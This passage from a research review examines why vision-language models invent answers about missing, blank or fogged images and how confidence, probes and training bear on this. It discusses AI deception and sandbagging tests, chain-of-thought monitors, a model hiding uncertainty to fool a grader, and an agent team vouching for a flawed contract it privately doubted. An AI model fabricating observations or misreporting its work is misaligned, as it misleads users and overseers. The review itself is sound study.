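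This instruction should have helped, because a model that tries to use the visual evidence should find none. The same models were able to acknowledge the problem or express doubt, since they had done so on many of the same questions without the instruction. Part of the rise may come from the judging rule, which passes any reply that expresses doubt. An instruction to rely on evidence could make a reply sound more confident without changing how often the model detects that the image is missing.

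A false statement that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply, but it gave the models a reason to believe there was an image.

In another check, Gemini 3 Pro answered more benchmark questions correctly without images when the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests that wording typical of tests may make a model more certain that there is an image, in which case it isn't hiding anything. "Only output an integer" and "Base your statements on the visual evidence" are typical of test prompts, and in training such prompts probably almost always came with a picture. This explanation would fit *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, which proposes that a model fills in the most likely image for the question. A model could do that without registering that the real image is missing.

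Researchers could separate these explanations by letting the model report the problem within the format, with a prompt such as "Only output an integer, or −1 if you can't read the chart." If GPT-5.2 then wrote −1 for missing charts but rarely for real ones, the original format had probably kept it from reporting the problem. But mentioning −1 might prompt the model to check, so this result would leave some doubt about whether it had detected the missing charts without that option.

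### Guessing and pretending to see

GPT-5.1 also did worse on benchmark questions without images when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess ("guess-mode") than when they didn't mention the missing image ("mirage-mode"). The guess-mode prompt told the model to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge" and asked it to explain its choice.

Accuracy was lower in guess-mode than in mirage-mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, mirage-mode did better in 23, guess-mode did better in five, and they tied in two. If the modes were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has at least two ways of operating. They think it relies cautiously on the text when told to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves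 as if an image were there.

Added caution alone might produce the same drop, without a second way of reasoning. GPT-5.1 got 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions right in mirage-mode, or 48 percent. If the notice made it decline to choose on a tenth of the questions and it otherwise answered as before, its score would fall to about 43 percent.

The instruction to guess changed other things too. A model might put less effort into a guess than into an answer, and "based on your knowledge" could steer it towards using its knowledge of medicine or physics and away from clues in how the options are worded. Having to give a reason could also favour answers that are easy to defend. A fairer test would add only the notice that the image is missing. Researchers could also keep the images and add only the request for a best guess with a reason. If accuracy also fell with the images present, much of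 the original drop would not be due to missing images.

The result is still relevant to whether GPT-5.1 had detected that the image was missing without saying so. If it had, the notice would have given it no new information. So if the notice itself caused the drop, the model probably hadn't fully taken the missing image into account before. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of the mechanism is an inference. Testing it would require studies of the model's internals.

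### Pressure to read the unreadable

In *Tone Matters*, Hong and colleagues showed models images that all lacked the requested detail, and varied how strongly the prompts demanded an answer. For a badge with an unreadable name, the mildest prompt was "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No," and a model answered no. When told to transcribe the name accurately, it answered "NATL GEOGRAPHIC", and when told that a transcription was required, it answered "NATURAL". In another example, the model said that the time on a watch wasn't clearly visible, but answered 3:13 to all four of the other prompts.

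The model's answers don't show that it knew the badge was unreadable and made up a name under pressure. Every picture in the set lacked the detail, so a model that answered no to everything would have been right every time. Each prompt was also a separate run, so the "no" from one run doesn't show what the model detected in another.

All three models made up details far more often with the second prompt than with the first. The prompts differ in question as well as tone, since the first asks whether the name is legible and the second asks for the name. He and Chen's models showed the same difference between being asked whether a question could be answered and being asked to answer it.

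The task stays the same from the second prompt onwards, so those results are a better test of pressure. As the prompts became more forceful, the fabrication rate fell for Qwen3-VL between the second and third prompts, for Qwen2-VL between the third and fourth, and for MiniCPM-V only at the fifth. If pressure simply made models hide what they had registered, these rates should have risen.

Some of the refusals were also misleading. When the harshest prompt told the model to give the name on the badge and not to refuse, the model replied that it should not disclose the name for privacy and security reasons. Under their rules, the human annotators counted any refusal as a success. But this reply implies that the badge has a readable name, so it hides the problem almost as well as an invented name would.

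### Black images and split beliefs

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked for cases where a model registers that an image is blank and answers anyway. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, with the real photograph and with a black image of the same size. They then measured how much more likely the black image made sentences such as "The image is completely black":

LAD = max over a of [S(a | black image, question) − S(a | real image, question)]

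Here a is one of the test sentences, and S is the average log probability that the model gives the sentence's tokens. Suppose the tokens of "The image is completely black" have a typical probability of 0.1 with a photograph of a kitchen and 0.5 with the black image. The difference in S is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 = 1.61, just above the threshold of 1.5 that Hong and Quan used.

They also measured how much the black image changed the probabilities of the words in the model's reply, and used another AI model to judge whether the reply made something up. They used these three checks to sort each model-question pair into one of four groups.

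| Group | "The image is black" becomes much likelier | Reply probabilities shift | What the model does | Share of 9,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Either | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | Little | Either | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | A lot | Answers | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | A lot | Declines or reports the blank image | 47.8% |

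The pairs labelled visual sycophancy come closest to cases where a model notices the problem but withholds it. Two people read a sample of the replies without seeing the labels. They agreed on 25 replies from this group, and judged that 20 of those gave no sign that the image was blank. Hong and Quan describe these models as having split beliefs.

The measurements don't fully support that description. The model never wrote "The image is completely black" in these replies. The researchers supplied the sentence and calculated how likely the model was to produce it. This shows that the model could describe the black image if it began to, much as He and Chen's models could judge a question when asked. The shift in probabilities can also occur without the model noticing the problem. If a model counts three dogs in a photograph and guesses two when the image is black, its probabilities shift because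 it has lost information, whether or not it has registered the black image as a reason not to answer.

Hong and Quan don't claim that the model uses the signal. They also point out that the models were under no pressure to please anyone, and suggest "visual akrasia" as an equally good name, after the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgement. The 28.1 percent is best read as the share of cases where information about the blank image was available but the model answered anyway.

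Earlier versions of the paper gave a much higher figure, 75.9 percent. They labelled a reply sycophantic if the model assigned it a higher probability than a fixed refusal sentence. But a model almost always assigns a higher probability to its own reply than to a sentence somebody else chose, even when that reply is a refusal. This rule mislabelled 4,299 replies that declined to answer or said the image was blank, and Hong and Quan withdrew the claim that visual sycophancy dominates.

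The models behaved very differently. Pixtral-12B fell into the sycophancy group on 72 percent of questions and acknowledged the blank image in only two of its 1,000 replies, while Qwen3-VL-32B declined 98 percent of the time. Yet both models, when given the black image, assigned a much higher probability on average to sentences about a black image. The difference must therefore come from how the models use that information, and Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of training are responsible.

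They also conclude that larger models of the same generation make up answers more often. This was true of Llama 3.2, whose rate on black images rose from 46 percent in the 11-billion-parameter version to 76 percent in the 90-billion-parameter version. But for Qwen2.5-VL, the overall rate fell from 46 to 40 percent. Only the share labelled sycophancy rose, because far fewer cases counted as language shortcuts. Size was also not the only difference between the models, since both larger ones ran in a compressed 4-bit form and the smaller ones did not.

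### What the reasoning contains

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, in a trace that the user may not see. If a model wrote in its trace that an image was missing but left this out of its answer, that would be much more direct evidence of suppressed reporting than a probability.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) comes close to such a test. It covered the critical parts of images with mosaics and found that reasoning models then reflected noticeably more on both the image and their own arguments, but still had only a limited ability to abstain. The extra reflection doesn't show that they had identified the mosaic as the problem, because models may also reflect more on a question that is merely hard.

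When there is no image at all, models seem not to notice, since the reasoning traces that Asadi and colleagues examined often described an imaginary one. Vohra's hedged mirages are still the best example of a split between what a model notices and how it answers, but that output included both the melanoma diagnosis and the admission that there was no image, so anyone who read all of it would have known.

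A trace that doesn't mention a missing image is weak evidence that the model didn't register the absence. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, OpenAI found cases where GPT-5.2 clearly stated in its trace that it should not use a hint, yet became more likely to choose a wrong answer. Something had influenced the answer without being acknowledged in the trace. Deliberate concealment looks much harder for these models. When OpenAI told GPT-5.4 to control its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in only 0.3 percent of 10,000-character traces. If a model had deliberated at length about whether to mention a missing X-ray, some of that deliberation would probably appear in its trace.

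A model's own reasoning trace can also mislead it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested models whose traces mix pictures and text. Changing the pictures barely affected the answers, but changing the text affected them considerably. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) planted a false claim about the image at the start of a model's reasoning to test whether the model would check it against the picture. It concluded, in the words of its title, that models "trust what they wrote over what they see".

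This suggests how a model could produce a detailed mirage without concealing anything. Suppose its reasoning about the missing X-ray begins with "The image shows a break in the sixth rib." If later steps rely on that sentence and never check the input, the model will produce a consistent diagnosis without ever detecting that the X-ray is missing.

### A flawed contract and a clean report

Fukui (2026) found in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* that a team of AI agents can also notice a problem and fail to report it. Fukui planted four contradictions in each of four long text documents. One contract, for instance, sent all disputes to arbitration in one section and some of them to a Tokyo court in another. Ten models reviewed the documents alone and in teams of five agents, each given different sections. Nine of the ten missed 21 to 38 percent of the contradictions alone and 74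 to 100 percent in teams.

Most of those misses are easy to explain because no agent had both halves of the contradiction. But Fukui also questioned each agent privately twice during a run, and in one run Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to have seen more than it reported. An agent wrote privately that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", and named the sections that a reader would have to compare. In its report, the team flagged none of the four contradictions and vouched for the quality of the work.

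Fukui compares this to anosodiaphoria, a condition in which patients admit their impairment when asked but show no concern about it. The comparison fits in one respect, since the agent also admitted the problem when asked. Fukui argues that the behavior was not sycophancy, because the agents had nobody to please and focused on the quality of the report and fairness to an absent colleague.

However, the private note describes terms that all favour the same party, which doesn't quite match the planted flaws, because a contract can be one-sided without contradicting itself. The private question may also have prompted the thought. The final report combined the work of several agents, so one agent's remark could have been lost along the way even if that agent wasn't indifferent. Fukui gives no rate for this behaviour because the automated judge was too unreliable. Across three versions of the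 judge's instructions, only 17 to 50 percent of the reports it flagged were real cases.

A hospital's agents could fail in the same way with the X-ray. If the agent that opened the file recorded an empty attachment, and another agent wrote the summary without that detail, the doctor would read a report with no warning even though the system had recorded the problem. The agents' combined records wouldn't show that any one of them had suppressed the warning.

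### When "deception" is the right word

OpenAI labels invented answers "deception" whether or not the model noticed that the chart was missing. The ordinary meaning of the word fits when the model writes "There is no chart, but the user wants a number" in its reasoning trace and then answers "The chart shows 7." It fits poorly when the model describes an imaginary chart in the trace, because the answer then matches the reasoning.

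OpenAI already has a method that could separate these cases. For the original GPT-5 report, it used an automated monitor to check the reasoning traces from a large sample of ordinary conversations for deception. The monitor flagged 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, 81 percent of its flags were correct, and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive responses. For GPT-5.2, the categories of deception included being more confident in the final answer than in the reasoning. The same kind of monitor could count how many of GPT-5.2's answers about missing charts followed a trace that mentioned the chart was missing, but the published figures for that test show only how often the model attempted an answer.

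In OpenAI's account of how models learn to deceive, the model has some awareness of the problem. During reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards good responses, a confident answer can fool the grader even when the model's reasoning indicates uncertainty. Training then reinforces leaving the uncertainty out. But the same rewards could teach a model not to check at all. If a grader rewards a plausible number but not "no chart came through", finding out that the chart is missing doesn't increase the model's reward.

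## Does confidence fall as the image gets worse?

In studies from 2026, the confidence of small open models mostly stays high while their accuracy falls sharply. A drop in confidence would be useful because it might reveal a missing chart even when the model doesn't report it. An application could then hold back the doubtful answers and ask the user for a better image.

### Three ways to measure confidence

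A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

c = (1/T) · Σ p(yₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave token t when writing it. If a model writes "rib fracture" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its confidence is their mean, 0.7. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67, which drops more when a single token is unlikely. Both scores measure the probability of the wording, so a model that splits its probability between "rib fracture" and "fractured rib" gets a lower score even though the diagnosis is the same.

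Researchers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten replies are "rib fracture", the confidence is 0.8. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but it requires ten replies instead of one and can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time.

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. Any chatbot user can do this, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and may write 90 by default.

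### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about clear X-rays, then answers the same questions with the same confidence after the X-rays are blurred.

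| Confidence | Answers | Right on clear X-rays | Right on blurred X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 57 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 34 | 16 |

On the clear X-rays, 57 of 60 is 95 percent and 34 of 40 is 85 percent, so the ECE is zero. On the blurred ones it is

0.6 × |0.50 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.85| = 0.45

The model's average confidence stayed at 91 percent when the images were blurred, while its accuracy fell from 91 to 46 percent. Its average confidence therefore matched its accuracy on clear images but was 45 points too high on blurred ones.

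AUROC, used earlier for probes, here means the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The clear X-rays have 91 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which make 91 × 9 = 819 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 57 × 6 = 342 pairs, and 375 pairs are tied, so the AUROC is (342 + 187.5) / 819 = 0.65. On the blurred X-rays it is 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

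Lowering average confidence on bad images is a different skill from telling right answers from wrong ones at the same level of damage. Suppose a model is right on 46 of 100 blurred X-rays. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.46, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and nobody could use its confidence to pick out the right answers. If it gave 0.95 to the right answers and 0.85 to the wrong ones, it would be far too confident, with an ECE of 0.48, but its AUROC would be 1 and an application could keep only the right answers by accepting those above 0.9.

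Mixing clear and blurred images in one test can hide a model's inability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones at each level of image quality. If the model gave a confidence of 0.91 to its answer on every clear X-ray and 0.46 on every blurred one, its AUROC across all 200 answers would be 0.76, even though right and wrong answers within each group had the same confidence.

### Confidence in fog

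The most detailed recent test comes from Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* They added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs, drew a red box around one object in each, and asked five small open models to name it from four options. They set the fog by its visibility V, the distance at which even a black object almost disappears, and reduced it in eight steps from 250 metres to just under 2. The share of an object's light that gets through the fog is

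t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

where z is the object's distance. For an object 13.8 metres away, the typical depth of these scenes, 42 percent of the light gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3 percent at 15.6 metres and 0.1 percent at 7.8 metres. (Another AI model estimated the distances, so the figures in metres are approximate.)

Accuracy fell as the fog thickened. Qwen3-VL-2B got 99 percent right on the original photographs, 97 percent at 62.5 metres, 74 percent at 15.6 metres and 38 percent at 7.8 metres. In the thickest fog, all five models were close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

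| Model | Accuracy without fog | Accuracy, thickest fog | Computed confidence, thickest fog | Stated confidence, thickest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 31% | 84% | 61% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 25% | 38% | None given |

Only SmolVLM2's computed confidence fell along with its accuracy, and it had been underconfident in light fog too. Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell appreciably to 61 percent, which was still twice its accuracy. Results were much the same in simulated murky water.

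The models were much better at ranking their answers by confidence. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC of computed confidence was 0.98 in light fog and still 0.89 at 15.6 metres, where the model got a quarter of the questions wrong. It dropped to 0.53 in the thickest fog, but this is hardly the model's fault, because when nothing is visible, right answers are lucky guesses that no confidence measure can separate from wrong ones. The model should still have been less confident overall in that fog, but its average confidence stayed at 81 percent.

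The computed scores may exaggerate the problem. Fauzan and Surya began each reply with "Answer:" and counted only the probabilities of the four option letters, rescaled to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a model gave A a probability of 8 percent, the other three letters a combined 2 percent, and everything else, including the start of "I can't tell", 90 percent. Its confidence in A would be 80 percent after rescaling, although the model was much more likely to write something else.

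In a separate run, Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B chose it 93 percent of the time and the other models almost always did, though SmolVLM2's result means little because it also chose that option for 96 percent of the clear photographs. So Qwen3-VL-2B could usually identify the fog as the problem when the options included it, but gave its confidence as 90 percent when they didn't. Asking models directly whether a question can be answered has a similar effect.

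The wording of the option mattered for that model, which chose a plain "I don't know" only 64 percent of the time. The type of question mattered even more. When asked whether the boxed object was a particular thing, such as a bus, the models answered "no" almost every time in thick fog, and except for SmolVLM2, they almost never chose the option to say the image was unclear. Three of them had a computed confidence of 100 percent but were right half the time.

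Asking for caution also did little to lower the models' confidence. On a subset of 300 photographs, the researchers told models to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence in the thickest fog rose from 90 to 96 percent, and InternVL3.5-2B's fell only from 94 to 90 percent.

Many studies use a standard set of image corruptions with severity levels from 1 to 5. Fauzan and Surya found that the fog in that set corresponds to a visibility of 55 to 110 metres, which hardly affects accuracy on this task. Models tested only up to level 5 would be confident and nearly always right.

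### Darkness, glare and noise

Ferdous tested two small models on 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish, and damaged the photographs in six ways at three levels. Qwen2-VL-2B kept at least 87 percent accuracy under compression, blur, glare, tilting and low resolution, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. In the worst lighting, with brightness cut to 15 percent and noise added, its accuracy dropped from 99 to 22 percent, but its stated confidence fell by 3 points and its computed confidence by 6.

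On most of the milder damage, the computed confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC usually above 0.9, while the stated confidence often did no better than chance. This result is the basis for the claim in the paper's title that models know when they are wrong. But there was only one wrong answer on the 100 clean photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 there means only that this answer received lower confidence than most of the right ones. The pattern across many conditions is more convincing than any single figure, although the conditions all reuse the same photographs.

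A follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), used the same set-up to compare two models of different sizes, both with weights stored in 4 bits.

| Measure, averaged over all conditions | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| AUROC of computed confidence | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The larger model's probabilities were a much better guide to its mistakes, but the percentages it stated were only slightly better. Compressing the small model from full precision to 4 bits lowered its computed AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80, even though its accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

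Ferdous also set a confidence threshold at which each model answered 90 percent of the questions about clean photographs, then applied the same threshold to the damaged ones. In the worst lighting, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 39 percent of the questions and got all of those right. Under severe glare, the smaller model answered 65 percent and got nearly a fifth of those wrong. So confidence can work as a warning for some models and some kinds of damage.

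Some caution is warranted with these figures because the full-precision 2-billion-parameter model got 60 percent right in the worst lighting here, compared with 22 percent in the earlier study. How Ferdous chose the prompts and scored the replies may explain part of that, but a 38-point difference on the same task suggests that results from tests this small depend a lot on the details.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, found the same gap on math problems with diagrams. As they added noise to the important parts of the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell sharply while its confidence stayed almost level. Their confidence score comes from log probabilities, so it doesn't run from 0 to 1. They then trained the model on pairs of original and noisy images, rewarding it for being less confident on the noisy ones.

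| Damage | Change in confidence, before → after training | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.32 → −1.39 | 66% → 64% | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Hidden parts | −0.24 → −1.13 | 66% → 65% | 0.54 → 0.56 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 → −1.29 | 65% → 64% | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 → −0.86 | 65% → 63% | 0.60 → 0.62 |

Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained model knows when an image gives it too little information. Training did make the model's confidence much more sensitive to image damage, but that confidence remained almost as badly calibrated as before and hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had therefore mostly learned to be less confident on damaged images.

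Larger models have also been overconfident on damaged images. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus at five levels of damage. As an image of a bridge in Kyoto became more blurred, Claude came to identify the place as Lake Como in Italy, and its stated confidence never fell below 60 percent. Those models are now several generations old, and none of the 2026 studies of image damage described here covers the leading commercial models.

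### What a stated percentage reflects

A model's stated confidence would be more useful if it reflected the doubts in the model's reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-4B, and asked the model for its confidence just before and just after each one. In 78.5 percent of cases the confidence changed by 2 points or less. In one example the model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

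A model that says "wait" and then fixes a mistake has good reason to become more confident, so we shouldn't expect confidence to fall after every hesitation. But confidence moved strikingly little in either direction.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the model's description of the image with a different one. The model's confidence barely changed in about 40 percent of cases. In a version that other researchers had trained to be better calibrated, it barely changed in 82 to 90 percent. A model that still has the image could be right to ignore a bad description of it. But the calibrated version was supposed to base part of its confidence on what it had seen. It seems instead to have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right, which would be enough to lower its ECE.

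### Confidence with a blank image

Researchers can test how much of a model's confidence comes from the image by replacing the image with a plain grey picture. When Fauzan and Surya did this, Qwen3-VL-2B's computed confidence was 82 percent and its stated confidence was 90 percent, practically the same as in the thickest fog. Gemma-4-E2B stated 99 percent. A confidence of 80 or 90 percent from these models is therefore no evidence that they saw anything.

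*VL-Calibration* (2026), the method behind the calibrated model that Yang and colleagues tested, makes the comparison during training. It hides part of the image and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. A large change suggests that the model was relying on the image. The method worked best with 80 percent of the image hidden, because lighter masking left too much visible. The model also produces separate confidence scores for its perception and its reasoning, which the method combines with a harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9 for reasoning and 0.3 for perception give 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6.

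Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, leave the model alone and train a probe to predict whether its answer will be right. During training the probe receives activations from the real image and from a black one. For questions the model answers correctly, the training adds a penalty of

max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black))

where c is the probe's confidence and γ is the minimum gap. With γ at 0.2, a probe that gave 0.9 for the real image and 0.8 for the black one would incur a penalty of 0.1. Afterwards the probe needs only the real image.

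This probe averaged an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 7 percent across five models and about 30,000 questions. Asking the models to rate their own answers gave an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 28 percent. An ordinary probe without the black images had 0.77 and 9 percent, so most of the advantage over self-rating came from reading the activations, and the contrast with a black image added a little.

*Look Before You Commit* (2026) tested models that write text by filling in tokens in any order. It blocked their access to the image just before they chose each token, and found that nearly 90 percent of their high-confidence choices hardly depended on the image. Many of those tokens would be words like "the" and "of", which a model can predict without the image. A model's average confidence over a long answer can therefore be high even if its confidence in the one word that matters is low.

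### Why good calibration doesn't reveal a missing image

Like the training loss, ECE depends only on the examples used to compute it, so a low ECE on valid X-rays doesn't show how confident a model will be when the X-ray is missing. Adding a few bad images to the test set changes ECE little. If 1 percent of the test images were blank, and a model answered those with a confidence of 0.9 but got only a quarter right, they would add at most 0.0065 to its ECE.

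Even perfect calibration when the image is missing wouldn't prevent mirages. Suppose a model can guess the right answer to 60 percent of a benchmark's questions from their wording, and states 60 percent confidence when it has no image. That confidence is accurate, but if the model says "the X-ray shows a rib fracture, 60 percent confident", the patient will still believe it looked at an X-ray. If a question's wording almost gives away the answer, the accurate confidence might be 95 percent.

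Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that answers that didn't depend on the particular image were right more often than the rest. They swapped each picture for a random one and checked whether the first token of the answer stayed the same. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it stayed the same on 37 percent of questions. The model got 73.5 percent of those right, compared with 65.9 percent of the others. A confidence score that predicts correctness should therefore be higher, on average, for answers whose first token stayed the same.

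Khanmohammadi and colleagues go too far in treating these as answers that the model gave without using the image. Nearly a third of their questions came from a test that asks whether some object is in the picture. If the correct answer is that there is no elephant, a random replacement probably has no elephant either, so a model that checked both pictures carefully would still give the same answer. But the general point holds, because a model can have good reason to be confident in its answer without having good reason to be confident that there was an image to look at.

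### The newest models and repeated mistakes

The best evidence on perception in the leading models of late 2026 comes from tests with good images and repeated sampling. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half include an image. The exam includes only questions that some earlier model had got wrong at least once, so it is harder than it looks.

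The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. A stricter score requires a model to answer all four correctly, four times each. On that score, the same five models averaged 86 percent, from 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If each answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and found that, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts.

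Agreement has a serious weakness as a measure of confidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. If it counts five mugs instead of four every time, its measured confidence would be 100 percent. The six wrong answers were not necessarily identical, but many were off by one or had a single wrong detail, and a model could easily repeat mistakes like these.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and longer reasoning did little to fix them. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 on questions about images.

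Some models expressed doubt when they were wrong. An AI judge found hedging or alternative answers in 39 percent of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A second judge found less hedging overall but ranked the three companies in the same order. However, nobody checked the correct answers for hedging. If Anthropic's models hedge just as often when they are right, their hedging doesn't help a user spot mistakes.

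## Can training or outside checks make models report missing input?

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when an image was missing by giving it tasks it couldn't complete and rewarding it for saying so. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as no network access. Others needed a browsing tool that OpenAI had switched off or set to return errors. In others, OpenAI had removed something essential from the request, such as the image the user was asking about.

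Training can encourage a model to check its input by rewarding it for correctly reporting when an image is missing. Suppose a fifth of the training questions are missing their image, and the grader gives one point for a correct answer when the image is present and one point for reporting that the image is missing when it is. A model that always answers averages at most 0.8 points per question, and one that always reports a missing image averages 0.2, so a model must check for the image to average 1.

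The resulting model, gpt-5-thinking, gave far fewer deceptive responses to missing charts than o3, but the two models differ in much more than this training, so the training may not account for the whole drop. None of the four tests OpenAI reported for the training measures how often the model says a chart is missing when it is there. The effect may not have lasted, since GPT-5.2 tried to answer more than half of the missing-chart questions even under lenient format rules.

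### Training on four versions of each question

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much more detailed experiment, which tested 15 training runs on ten open models. Its two-stage method is called TIDE, short for Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence.

The first stage trains only the projector, to match questions with their images. For each question there are five candidates: the right image, a wrong one from the same domain, a wrong one from another domain, and the images of two other questions. The loss is

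−log [ exp(s₀/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

where s₀ is the cosine similarity between the question's vector and the right image's vector, the sum runs over all five candidates, and τ is 0.2. If all five similarities are equal, the loss is log 5 = 1.61. If the right image scores 0.5 and the others 0.3, it falls to 0.90. The answer to the question plays no part.

The second stage trains low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears with its valid image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The model learns to give the correct answer when shown the valid image and to write, "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank," when shown the black one. For either wrong image, it learns to write that the image doesn't show what the question is about. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this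 stage took about half an hour on one graphics processor, and the first took about two hours.

Ahmed and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 new questions, again in four versions each. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using a caption of the image the tested model had received. A reply passed if it acknowledged the problem or correctly described a wrong image. The mirage rate fell in all 15 runs, from 45.0–88.2 percent before training to 2.9–18.1 percent after.

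The four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same method and data, and differed only in their random seed.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirages, black image | 73.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, other-domain image | 23.7% | 6.7% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, same-domain image | 37.5% | 35.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 30.9% | 24.4% |
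| Valid images declined | 2.6% | 3.5% | 23.8% | 25.0% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Valid images, correct answer | 47.0% | 52.6% | 46.4% | 45.7% | 51.7% | 49.1% |

Training almost eliminated mirages on black images, but it worked much less well on wrong images from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray. With seed 0, the model produced nearly as many mirages on these wrong images as before. With seeds 1 and 2, the rate fell by more than half, but the model also declined about a quarter of the valid images.

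The judge overcounts mirages. Two people labelled 420 replies without knowing which model wrote them, and a third settled their disagreements. By their labels, only 60 percent of the replies the judge flagged as mirages were mirages, though it missed very few real ones. The trained model declines in fixed sentences that are easy to recognize, so the overcounting probably inflates the rates before training more than those after it. The true improvement may be somewhat smaller than measured, but the five audited versions of the model rank in the same order by the human labels as by the judge's.

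A larger gap is that no trained model was given a question without an image. A black image still takes up the usual number of tokens, so these results don't show what a TIDE-trained model would do after a failed upload. An application could insert a black image whenever a file is missing, but if it can detect that, it might as well tell the user.

The training carried over to new material. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, mirages fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent while accuracy stayed about the same. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of the ten domains out of the second stage, mirages still fell in that domain. But learning to decline bad images apparently did not reduce ordinary hallucinations, since the trained model did no better than the original on HallusionBench, which tests for invented content in usable images.

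### What false abstention costs

In most applications, valid images far outnumber invalid ones, so even a modest rate of false abstention affects many images. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 images to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ten of them are invalid, in the same mix as in the test. Compared with the original model, the seed 1 version would prevent about four mirages and wrongly decline about 210 more valid images. The seed 0 version would prevent about three mirages and wrongly decline about nine more valid images.

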